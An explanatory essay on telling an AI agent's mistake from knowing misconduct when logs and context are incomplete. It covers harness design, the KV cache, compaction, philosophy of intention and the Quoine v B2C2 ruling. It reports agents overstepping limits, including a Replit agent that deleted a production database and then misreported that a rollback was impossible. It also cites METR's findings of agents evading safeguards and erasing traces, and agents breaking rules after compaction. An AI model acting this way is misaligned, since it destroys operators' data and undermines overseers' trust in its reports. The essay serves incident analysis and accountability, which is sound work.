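# Judging whether an AI system made a mistake or acted knowingly when its records and memory are incomplete

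## What an AI system records and what it can remember

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, a system that produces text piece by piece, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, run servers and deal with customers. When an agent does harm, someone has to work out whether it made a mistake, part of it malfunctioned, or it acted knowingly. People have long asked this about one another, using documents, witnesses and the accused's own memory. An agent often leaves far more records than a person would, and its memory works quite differently from a person's, but both the records and the memory can be incomplete.

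In an invented case, a software company tells an agent to delete old test databases and leave customer data alone. The agent starts at 2.00 pm. Its log (the record of inputs, outputs and tool calls that the surrounding software keeps) has a gap from 2.10 to 2.50, and by the end of the gap the customer database is gone. An engineer stops the agent, restarts it and asks what happened, and it answers, "I made a mistake."

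The company now has three questions. The first is what happened in those forty minutes, including which command removed the database and whether the agent issued it. The second is whether the deletion was a mistake, roughly an unintended departure from the agent's instructions. The third is whether the agent knew the relevant facts, for instance that this was the live database. An agent could know that a database is live and still delete it by mistake because it misread its instructions. Or a scheduled clean-up script could have deleted the database while the agent was doing something else, in which case the agent confessed to something it didn't do. The agent's four words address only the second question, and they are weak evidence unless whatever produced them had some access to what happened.

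### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness (or scaffold) combines the user's request, the standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the working environment into one text. The model reads the text and produces a continuation, which is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a terminal command. The model can't run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model for the next continuation. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single request, until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call.

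A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. The transcript is the full text of a run, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and the results. A context has a maximum length, and when a run exceeds it, the harness replaces the text in the context with a shorter generated summary, a step called compaction.

Each request to the model contains all the earlier ones, which helps an investigator. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If the agent's permissions change partway through a run, Codex keeps the earlier permissions message and adds a new one later in the prompt. So unless compaction has occurred, the last full request of a run contains everything the model had read up to that point, in order, including which permissions the harness had announced and when. In the invented case, a log that lists only new events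 has a forty-minute gap, which a copy of the full request that the harness sent at 2.51 might fill.

### The records and who writes them

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, a loop of steps, and outputs, and marks which component produces each item. Five kinds of record matter most to someone investigating a deletion.

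| Record | Who writes it | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The model, often through a planning tool | A newer plan overwrites it, or the model never wrote one |
| Reasoning text (what a model writes to itself before acting) | The model | The provider passes on only a summary, or the harness drops it |
| Tool-call log | The harness; the tool's provider may keep another | Crash, deletion, retention limits, logging switched off |
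| Final report | The model, at the end of its turn | The run stops before the model writes one |
| Changes in the outside world | The tools that the agent used | Later activity, or a hasty repair, covers the traces |

Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the task, the harness and the model's provider, which can make it hard to find out exactly what the agent saw. In Codex, for example, the user's machine supplies the tool list and the instructions, but OpenAI's server decides the order in which the model receives them and controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. As a result, the copy on the user's disk doesn't exactly match what the model read.

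Reasoning text is the record an investigator would most want because, as Kirgis and colleagues observe, intent often shows up there before any outward action reflects it. It is also the record the customer is least likely to have in full. OpenAI's server returns the model's reasoning to Codex as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Codex sends the block back with the next request and the server decrypts it, so the model can use its earlier reasoning but the customer cannot read it. For customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data, Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps only the decryption key, which leaves the customer with the only copy of the block. If the customer discards it, only the summary remains.

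Tool calls leave traces in more than one place. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the logs of the deployer, the company that operates the agent and serves it to users, from those of the tool provider. The deployer's log may be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's for understanding what the tool did. In the invented case, the tool provider's log may be more valuable, because the firm that hosts the database may well have its own entry for the delete command, with a time and an account name. A fault in the harness would not have affected that entry.

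A tool-call log can be thin or absent even if nobody has tampered with it. Chan and colleagues describe model providers that offered business customers a service with no logging of inputs or outputs, or the right to have logs deleted after a certain time. Google's no-logging arrangement still kept them for 72 hours, for practical reasons, but a company that noticed a problem on the fifth day would be too late to use them. Some logs hold only actions above a certain level of significance, so the small steps that led up to a big one are never recorded. A monitoring filter can inspect every command an agent issues and store none of them. An agent can also start other agents to do part of its work, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for detecting this were lacking. The command that removed the database could therefore be in the log of a sub-agent that nobody has thought to look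 for. Logs can also be lost by accident. A harness that holds log entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches will lose the last batch if it crashes before writing it. An agent with permission to delete files as part of a tidying job may delete its own log.

The final report is the message that ends the model's turn. Bolin's example is "I added the `architecture.md` you asked for", and the harness treats such a message as the signal that the work is over. One has to check separately whether the file exists. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database, and the user, Jason Lemkin, asked it whether the deletion could be undone. According to *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), the agent answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Trying the rollback showed that both claims were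 wrong.

### Where the past can sit in a model

All of this is paper. What the agent itself retains is a separate matter, and there are four places to look.

The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running the model does not change them, so they will hold no record of what happened at 2.30 that afternoon unless somebody later trains the model on text about it.

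Next comes the context, which is ordinary text and which the harness supplies afresh at each step.

From the context the model computes a large set of internal values, and these are the part that people most often get wrong. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes for each token a key and a value, both lists of numbers. When it processes a later token it computes a query as well, compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, and draws in their values according to how well they match. For the token at position *p*, in one of the many parallel units that do this work,

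$$\text{output}_p=\sum_{j\le p}\alpha_{pj}V_j,\qquad \alpha_{pj}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_p\cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are the query, key and value, *d* is their length, and the softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to one. The sum runs only over positions up to *p*. Nothing that comes later in the text can alter what the model computed earlier, so the server can store the keys and values and reuse them. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) is careful to separate it from the weights: the cache derives from one particular context, and it grows with every token that the model reads or writes.

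Finally, the agent can use its tools to write external notes, such as files, to-do lists and memory documents, and read them later. These notes survive a restart, but they contain only what the model wrote down, and the model reads them the same way it reads any other text.

When a user adds a question to the end of an existing conversation, the model's answer can draw on the internal values behind its earlier words, which are either still cached or computed again. This is the standard objection to a claim people often make when explaining chatbots to newcomers, that a model has no short-term memory at all. According to that claim, a model has access only to the words it wrote and loses the thinking behind each word as soon as the word is out, so any reason it later gives for an answer can match the real one only by coincidence.

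When new text is added to the end of an ordinary language model's input, the earlier words keep their positions and the internal states of their tokens don't change. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains why the internal states stay the same, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this property as a formal proposition called causal prefix invariance. Defenders of the simple version are therefore wrong to reply that such a model's earlier thinking can't come back intact because the words' positions will have changed and the model will interpret early words in the light of later ones. They compare the model to a writer who rereads an old essay without reliving the writing of it, but the comparison is wrong because the model's earlier internal states are unchanged.

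Sceptics have better arguments for doubting that a model can explain its earlier actions. At each layer, a later token can use only what earlier tokens had produced by that same layer. Anything the model worked out in its late layers is therefore available only in late layers, which leaves little room to turn it into an explanation. The final layer's output, which is used to choose the next word, isn't cached. The software also usually picks that word at random from among the likely ones, so if a deletion depended on such a pick, the model's state never contained a reason for it. Above all, a model can have a state without being able to describe it, and it's unclear why training would have rewarded accurate descriptions over ones that merely sound human.

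*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can read its earlier states. Researchers planted a known concept in a model's cache, removed the interference, and then asked the model about the concept. The concept was nowhere in the text, so a correct answer had to come from the cached values. With suitable prompting, accuracy reached 84.0 per cent, which shows that the model doesn't forget everything at once. The ability could also be visible in the model's intermediate layers when it was too weak to show in ordinary answers. But a planted concept is much cruder than a reason for deleting a database, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can report such a reason.

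### What a restart brings back

The original cache is usually gone by the time anyone investigates. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a guide on an individual's website, gives the cache lifetime for OpenAI's models as five to ten minutes of inactivity and an hour at most, or up to 24 hours for certain models. A restart (a new run of the same model with all, part or none of the earlier text restored) has to build a new cache from whatever text is available.

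If the engineer has every token, running them through the same weights will in principle reproduce the original cached values. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache can be recomputed exactly from the model's running internal state and so carries no additional information. They removed the cache from six small models and got identical output over 30 tokens.

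In practice, computers round these numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and recomputed runs of three open models on maths problems. Every pair of runs ended up with different text at the standard 16-bit precision, but the differences in the text disappeared at higher precision. Length probably explains part of the disagreement with Qasim and colleagues, since small errors may not change the choice of a word within 30 tokens.

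*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) provides the most useful measurements for an investigator. Lorup ran a model of 14 billion parameters on 200 difficult questions, paused it partway through each, and let it continue twice, once from the cache it had built while writing and once from a cache it built by reading the identical text in one go. At 16-bit precision the two caches never matched exactly, and the median difference was about 1.2 per cent. The next token was the same all 200 times, but 166 of the pairs eventually diverged, typically after 88 more tokens. In 49 pairs the answers differed, and in 20 one answer was right and the other wrong. None of this happened at higher precision. When Lorup swapped the two caches, the continuation followed the cache in every divergent case tested. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time, as in live writing, reproduced it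 exactly in all 12 trials. Lorup tested one family of models on one kind of machine, and other set-ups may diverge more or less.

An agent restarted from its complete transcript is therefore a very close copy of the agent that acted. If something in the original agent's state at 2.30 represented the database as live, something in the rebuilt state very likely does too. The restarted agent's exact sentences are less reliable, because in an answer of several hundred words, rounding differences alone could have changed what it says.

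Completeness, however, requires the same version of the model, the provider's system message, every tool result and the full reasoning. In Codex, it also requires the encrypted blocks, which an engineer leaves out by pasting the readable log into a new session.

Each token's internal state depends on all the tokens before it, so cutting out a passage removes that passage's states and alters every state after it. Suppose the engineer in the invented case restarts the agent from the log as it stands. The model's input would contain an instruction to leave customer data alone, ten minutes of routine work, a gap until 2.50, when the database is gone, and then a person's question about what happened. The obvious continuation is "I made a mistake", whether the agent or the clean-up script deleted the database. The agent has no private memory of the missing period, so it can only infer what happened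 from the same log the engineer has. It also wouldn't detect a substitution in the log, because a model computes its internal states from whatever text it receives, whether it wrote that text itself, another model wrote it, or somebody edited it.

With no conversation history, an AI system has only the question to go on. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes new conversations in which the blogger demanded apologies for things that had never happened. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive without giving enough weight to the giraffe's lack of executive competence, and for advising the sale of a cow for three beans. In case it was only playing along with the absurd examples, the blogger also complained about ordinary advice, to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and said it had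 mistakenly used a generic planting time better suited to tomatoes or beans.

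## What counts as a mistake and what counts as acting knowingly

ChatGPT apologised for advice about radishes that it had never given, so there was no advice that could have been mistaken. Calling something a mistake requires comparing either an act with a standard or a record with the facts, and it matters a great deal which of the two should have matched the other.

### Errors in the act and errors in the record

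Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between a mistake in acting and a mistake in recording with an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difference is now called "direction of fit". The shopper has to make his purchases match his list, while the detective has to make his list match the purchases. This holds whether the shopper wrote his list himself or got it from his wife.

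An agent's instructions, and any plan it writes for itself, are like the shopping list. The log and the final report are like the detective's notes. In the invented case, suppose that the agent planned to delete a database called `test_14` and the log records its deletion, but `test_14` is still there and the customer database is gone. The plan and the log agree, but the log is wrong about `test_14`. The agent may have deleted the wrong database, or its command may have failed and the clean-up script may have deleted the customer database. Comparing the plan with the log would not reveal any of this, so an investigator also has to compare at least one of them with the databases themselves.

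Some documents are both instructions and records. An agent's to-do list tells it what to do next and records what it has ticked off. A compaction summary starts out as a record of the earlier text, and the model then reads it as instructions. If the summary leaves out the sentence about customer data, the error in the record becomes an error in the instructions, which the agent may then follow exactly. Plans need the most care because an agent can edit them to match what it has already done, for example by deleting the customer database and then adding the deletion to its plan. Anyone who finds that the plan and the act agree still has to establish which came first.

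### Slips, lapses, bad plans and broken rules

Direction of fit helps to locate an error but doesn't explain how it happened. To explain that, accident investigators often use a classification from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). Reason defines an error as a planned series of actions that fails to achieve what the person intended, when the failure isn't due to chance. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, as when someone pours orange juice on their cereal. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In what Reason calls a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan was bad. People ordinarily call all three "mistakes", so "planning mistake" is a clearer name for Reason's narrow sense.

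James Reason distinguishes errors from violations, in which a person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning harm. A driver who speeds to get to work on time commits a violation. A malfunction is neither, because it happens when a component fails to work as designed, regardless of what anyone intended.

| Kind | What goes wrong | How it could destroy the customer database |
|---|---|---|
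| Slip | The plan is sound but the action differs from it | The agent plans to delete `test_14` and writes `live_14` in the command |
| Lapse | A planned step drops out | The agent plans to check every database for active users and stops checking after the fifth |
| Planning mistake | The agent carries out its plan, which is a bad one | The agent assumes that any database with no recent log-ins is a test database |
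| Violation | The agent departs from a rule on purpose | The agent has the rule about customer data in view and deletes the database anyway, to free space |
| Malfunction | A component doesn't work as designed | The harness sends a correct command to the wrong server |

Reason's classification fits people better than it fits language models because its kinds of error correspond to stages of human thought and action: making a plan, remembering it, and carrying it out. In an agent, the same model writes both the plan and the command, so calling an error a slip means that the two texts don't match. If the agent never wrote a plan, a slip and a planning mistake can both leave only a command with the wrong name in it.

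The random element in a model's choice of words also makes some errors hard to classify. Suppose the model gave `test_14` a 98 per cent chance and `live_14` a 2 per cent chance, and the software randomly picked `live_14`. Every component worked as designed, so "malfunction" seems wrong. Reason excludes chance, but he presumably had in mind things like falling meteorites, not a random draw inside the system that acts. "Slip" is probably the best word, although no inattention was involved.

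One deletion can also be a mistake by one standard and not by another, so the claim that an agent made a mistake is incomplete without a standard. Suppose the engineer had given the agent a list of fourteen databases to delete and had included the customer database through a typing error. The company wanted to keep its customer data, so by the company's standard the deletion was a mistake, and the engineer made it. By the standard of the agent's instructions, there was no mistake, because the agent deleted what was on the list. The agent might have failed to meet some further standard, such as a standing instruction to ask about anything that looks dangerous, but someone would have to produce that instruction.

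### "Knowingly" in criminal law

Calling the deletion a violation implies that the agent knew about the rule. The best-known legal definition of acting knowingly is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for American state legislatures. Section 2.02 ranks four states of mind. People act purposely if their conscious object is to do the act or bring about the result. They act knowingly with respect to the nature of their conduct or its circumstances if they are aware of them, and with respect to a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to perceive such a risk when they should have.

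The Code also covers people who deliberately avoid finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, a person counts as knowing it if they were aware of a high probability that it was true, unless they actually believed it was false. A courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs, and doesn't open it for that reason, therefore counts as knowing about them. The exception applies to a courier who sincerely believes the suitcase contains clothes, even if that belief is unreasonable.

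The Code is useful here because it treats knowledge separately for each element of an act. The deletion has at least four elements: that the agent was issuing a delete command, that the target was the customer database, that its instructions ruled this out, and that the data would be permanently lost. An agent that misread a label might know only that it was deleting something. One that wrongly believed there was a nightly backup might know everything except that the loss was permanent. Anscombe made the same point with the example of a man who may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. No one can answer whether the agent "knew what it was doing" without specifying which description of the act they mean.

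Suppose the agent could have run a status command to find out whether the database was live, and didn't. If it thought it highly probable that the database was live, the Code would treat that as knowledge. If it saw only a real but modest risk, that would be closer to recklessness. If it never considered the possibility, one could allege negligence at most. The agent skipped the same check in all three cases, so the missing check alone can't show which one occurred.

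### Definitions in terms of probability and value

Those legal definitions depend heavily on the word "aware", and it's not obvious how to apply it to software. Some computer scientists have tried to get by with probabilities instead. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, describes an agent by its "epistemic state". This consists of the situations that the agent considers possible (including how causes work in them), the probability it gives to each before acting, and the value it places on each way that things could turn out. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome *φ*, the difference that the action makes is

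$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi\text{ if }a)-\Pr(\varphi\text{ if }a')\bigr)$$

and the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(a')-c(a),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

where *c* is the cost of an action and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The fraction makes allowance for alternatives that would have been expensive. Nobody much blames a man for failing to save a stranger at the price of his own life. The larger *N* is, the less cost counts as an excuse.

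Applied to the deletion, the formula compares deleting the database at once with asking the engineer first. If asking has a cost of 1, deleting has a cost of 0 and *N* is 10, the fraction is 0.9. Suppose also that asking would certainly have saved the data. If the agent gave a probability of 0.05 to the database being live, *δ* is 0.05 and the degree of blameworthiness is 0.045. If it gave a probability of 0.9, the degree is 0.81.

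Halpern leaves open whose probabilities go into the formula, so that an agent can't escape blame by having foolish beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning may sincerely think the drug harmless. Both should be judged by the probabilities they ought to have had. If the AI agent gave the database a 0.05 chance of being live when everything in its context pointed to 0.9, the formula yields 0.045 with the agent's own probabilities and 0.81 with the ones it should have had. The 0.045 roughly reflects what the agent knew. It would be a bad error to report the 0.81, which reflects what a competent agent would have known, as a measure of what this agent knew.

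Halpern counts an action as intended if the agent had at least one other option and expected no other option to turn out better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no other option, so the seizure isn't intended. The case is similar when a harness sends a model's command to the wrong server, because the model never chose between the two servers. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome.

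What an agent intended depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In one of Halpern's examples, a man rescues one person and keeps his new shoes clean, when he could have rescued two people and ruined the shoes, or done nothing. Compared only with doing nothing, he intended to save a life. If the comparison includes rescuing two people, he also intended to save his shoes. The same applies if the agent deleted the database with a raw command when it could have used an approved tool that asks a human for confirmation. It intended to clear space, and if the comparison includes the approved tool, it also intended to avoid the wait for confirmation, assuming it placed some value on speed. An investigator who leaves the approved tool out of the comparison will miss that second intention.

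Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that Halpern's definition wrongly allows an agent to intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. Their own version starts from a simple test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers would say that Bob had direct intent as to the money and, at most, indirect intent as to the car. In the Model Penal Code's terms, he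 destroyed the car knowingly but not purposely.

The same distinction applies to two versions of the deletion. In one, the customer database shares a disk with the test databases, and the agent wipes the whole disk because that is quicker. Even if the customer data were going to be lost anyway, the agent would still have a reason to wipe the disk, since the test databases would still be on it. It may have known that the customer data would be lost, but it didn't intend to destroy them. In the other version, an engineer has told the agent to free 500 gigabytes, and the customer database is the only thing large enough. Destroying it is then the means of freeing the space, and Ward and colleagues count means as intended. The log entry might be much the same in both versions.

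Ward and colleagues also offer a definition based only on the agent's behaviour. It agrees with the other definition if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it still finds the best action when its circumstances change. That is a strong condition, and an agent that has just deleted the wrong database is unlikely to meet it.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

All of these definitions take the agent's beliefs as given. But developers don't write a table of probabilities into a language model, so it is not obvious what it would mean for a model to believe that a database is live. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state inside a model should meet to count as belief-like. Such a state works like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, which the model then uses in generating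 text.

One condition is accuracy, meaning that the tags should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. The condition has to allow for some false beliefs, because if the agent took the live database for a test copy, that false belief is what the investigator hopes to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing the method on settled facts before applying it to false beliefs. Here that might mean first checking whether the supposed tag is right about other databases on the same system that caused no trouble.

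Coherence means that the tags should be logically consistent. If the model tags "this database is live" as true, it should tag "this database is not live" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the tag. When Herrmann and Levinstein examined an earlier method, which used probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numbers), accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the sentences included negations. The probes failed this basic requirement, so they weren't detecting belief.

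Uniformity requires the same kind of tag, read in the same way, across different subjects. A state that distinguished true from false claims about the locations of cities but not about the sizes of numbers would not meet this requirement.

The last condition is that the model uses the tag to guide what it does. This condition matters most for someone investigating a harm. An outsider might be able to work out from information in the model that the database was live, even if the model never used that information. In that case, it would be wrong to say that the model knew.

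All four conditions are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself, because too many other properties look like truth on any practical set of test sentences. Examples include "true and easy to verify online" and "what most Westerners believe." In the database case, the agent may well represent that the engineer believes the database is a test copy, and someone looking for the agent's own belief could easily mistake that representation for it.

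One of their reasons for looking inside the model has weakened since 2024. They argued that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs, because the model doesn't plan over long periods and only outputs text. An agent that spends an hour running commands on a company's servers provides much more behaviour to examine, at least for the parts of the hour that were logged.

### "Knowingly" in incident ratings

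People who assess AI incidents already use the word "knowingly". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected incidents from companies' public documents, from companies' private reports, and from its own tests, where agents had cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) charts them on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. The overreach scale comes with the question "How far beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries did the agent knowingly go?" Examples include breaking out of a restricted environment, getting round a safeguard and using resources not meant for the agent. The deceptiveness scale covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing traces.

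Separating the two scales is sensible because an agent can go far beyond its instructions openly, or lie about a trivial slip. The wording also implies that overreach does not measure damage. If the agent in the invented case honestly mistook the customer database for a test copy, it scores low on overreach even though the company has lost everything.

The Progress Report gives no test for "knowingly", which could mean knowing about the act or also knowing that it is off limits. An agent might know that it is using a certain password without knowing that it isn't allowed to. If knowing about the act is enough, almost any deliberate command outside the user's intended scope counts as overreach. If the agent must also know about the boundary, a rater needs evidence of what the agent had read and how it had understood it. The second reading seems more natural, but it is much harder to apply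 when part of the context is missing. The choice also affects how to interpret METR's finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to complete it. If knowing about the act is enough, some of that overreach could be misunderstanding.

### Whether a model can know anything

METR's wording assumes that an AI agent can act knowingly. Some people think this is literally true, some treat it as a convenient way of speaking, and others think only people and firms know things.

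People who take literally the claim that an AI system knows something usually have a functional view of knowledge. On this view, a state counts as knowledge because it responds to evidence, is generally right, and guides action, whether it is in a brain or a computer. The most common objection is that a language model only predicts the next word and so can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce. Whether language models also track the truth has to be investigated, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

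On the functional view, there is a fact about what the agent knew at 2.30, even if no trace of it survives. Two agents could issue the same command when only one of them has a state that marks the database as live and is available to guide its choices. Only that agent would be acting knowingly. Intermediate cases are harder. A person can know that a database is live without having it in mind while typing, and something similar seems possible for a model. In that case the agent knew that the database was live, but the deletion was still a slip.

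To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that if these predictions are reliable and detailed, there is no deeper question about whether it really has beliefs. He denied the common reading that this makes beliefs a useful fiction, because he thought that the patterns in behaviour are real and that one would miss them without the stance. But on his view, nothing inside the system has to correspond to each belief. Dennett liked to repeat a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped one to play against the program, although there was nothing in the code about this.

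Dennett's approach is practical because it requires only a log. If the agent believed that the database was live, we would expect it to have made a copy first, warned someone, or at least treated this database differently from the other thirteen. If it did none of these things, that counts against the belief. But different sets of beliefs can predict the same behaviour. An agent that took the database for a test copy would delete it, and so would an agent that knew it was live but had misread its instructions as permitting the deletion. If nothing else in the log distinguishes these explanations, the remaining option is to predict how the agent would behave in other situations under each set of beliefs and, where possible, test those predictions. If even that didn't separate them, Dennett would say that there was nothing further to know, though the owner of the database might not be satisfied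 with that answer.

The view that only people and firms know things is closest to existing law, and judges have applied it to automated trades that no person was watching. The leading judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also by far the largest trader supplying it with offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made its offers, so the program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped making new offers. Over six days the list of offers dwindled. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

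The best price available came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its software needed a price to work from even when there were no other offers, so a director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a fallback of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether. The two programs made thirteen trades at roughly 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

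Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Both parts of the argument were hard to apply because no person had been present when the contracts were made. The majority pointed out that the programs had done exactly what their programmers had written them to do, so it was unclear what mistake there could have been in the contracts. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances, not the terms. As in the earlier point about standards, every program followed its instructions and the result was still one that everyone concerned would call absurd.

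The majority held that when a contract is made by deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, the relevant state of mind is the programmer's. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract, so a programmer who learned of a mistake after writing the program and let it run to profit from that mistake would still have the relevant knowledge. A person has actual knowledge if they knew of the mistake or shut their eyes to the obvious, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable person in their position would have known. In either case, the question was whether Boonen had programmed the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at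 it, and mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his firm. To know of the buyers' mistake, he would have had to foresee the whole chain of events that began with the passwords.

The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that this proved he knew there had been a mistake. The majority replied that the email showed, at most, what he thought after seeing the trades. The same objection applies when an agent says "I made a mistake" after being told that the customer data are gone.

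Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, thought it odd to require Boonen to have known in advance about a breakdown that nobody could have predicted. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. Boonen himself had given the obvious answer as soon as he looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them haven't agreed to be bound by every malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades. The majority found his test artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had given up the chance to look at each deal before it went through.

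Applying the majority's approach to the deletion means identifying the programmer, who could be the company that trained the model, whoever wrote the harness, or the engineer who wrote the instructions. None of them knew at 2.30 that the customer database was about to be deleted. Unless one of them had foreseen this kind of accident and let the agent run anyway, the finding would be that nobody acted knowingly, whatever was going on inside the model. Mance's test works better when the log has a gap, because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind at the time. Any competent engineer, shown the command and the database it was aimed at, would have said at once that something had gone badly wrong. That establishes an error, but it doesn't help to decide whether the agent knew the database was live.

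It's doubtful how far the majority's rule extends to language models. The Singapore Court of Appeal reasoned that a deterministic program can only do what its programmer programmed it to do. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, and a lawyer could ask him why, but nobody had in that way chosen the command that deleted the database. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, discusses non-deterministic systems that operate without a human in the loop.

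A court may have good reasons to hold only people and firms accountable, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat still needs to know whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy or recognised it and deleted it anyway. Better labels would probably fix the first problem but not help with the second, so the engineer has to distinguish the two, even without calling the difference "knowledge".

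## Memory lost before the act and memory lost after it

Information lost before an act changes what the system knew when it acted, but information lost afterwards changes only what people can show. In the invented case, the agent's instructions at 2.00 included a rule to leave customer data alone. Suppose it deleted the customer database at 2.30. If the harness had dropped the rule from the model's context at 2.20, the agent may no longer have known about the rule when it acted. If a retention limit instead wiped the rule from the company's log a week later, the company lost only a way to prove what the agent knew at 2.30.

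Whether memory was lost before or after an act depends on which act is being examined. A compaction at 2.20 comes before a deletion at 2.30 but after one at 2.10, so an investigator has to consider each act separately. The log alone can't establish what the agent knew, because a harness can keep the full history on disk while the model works from a summary. An engineer who finds a rule against the deletion in the log may wrongly conclude that the agent knew about it at 2.30. The investigator needs the last text that the harness sent to the model before the delete command.

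### How compaction changes what an agent knows

When a harness compacts an agent's context, it typically has a model write the summary, often the same model that runs the agent, and it often keeps the most recent messages unchanged. Developers design these summaries to help the agent continue its task, so a summary can easily leave out a standing rule that doesn't bear on the next step.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then some routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the rule still in the context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for one model to 59 per cent for two others. Longer contexts can also make models less reliable, so Chen tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1,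 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

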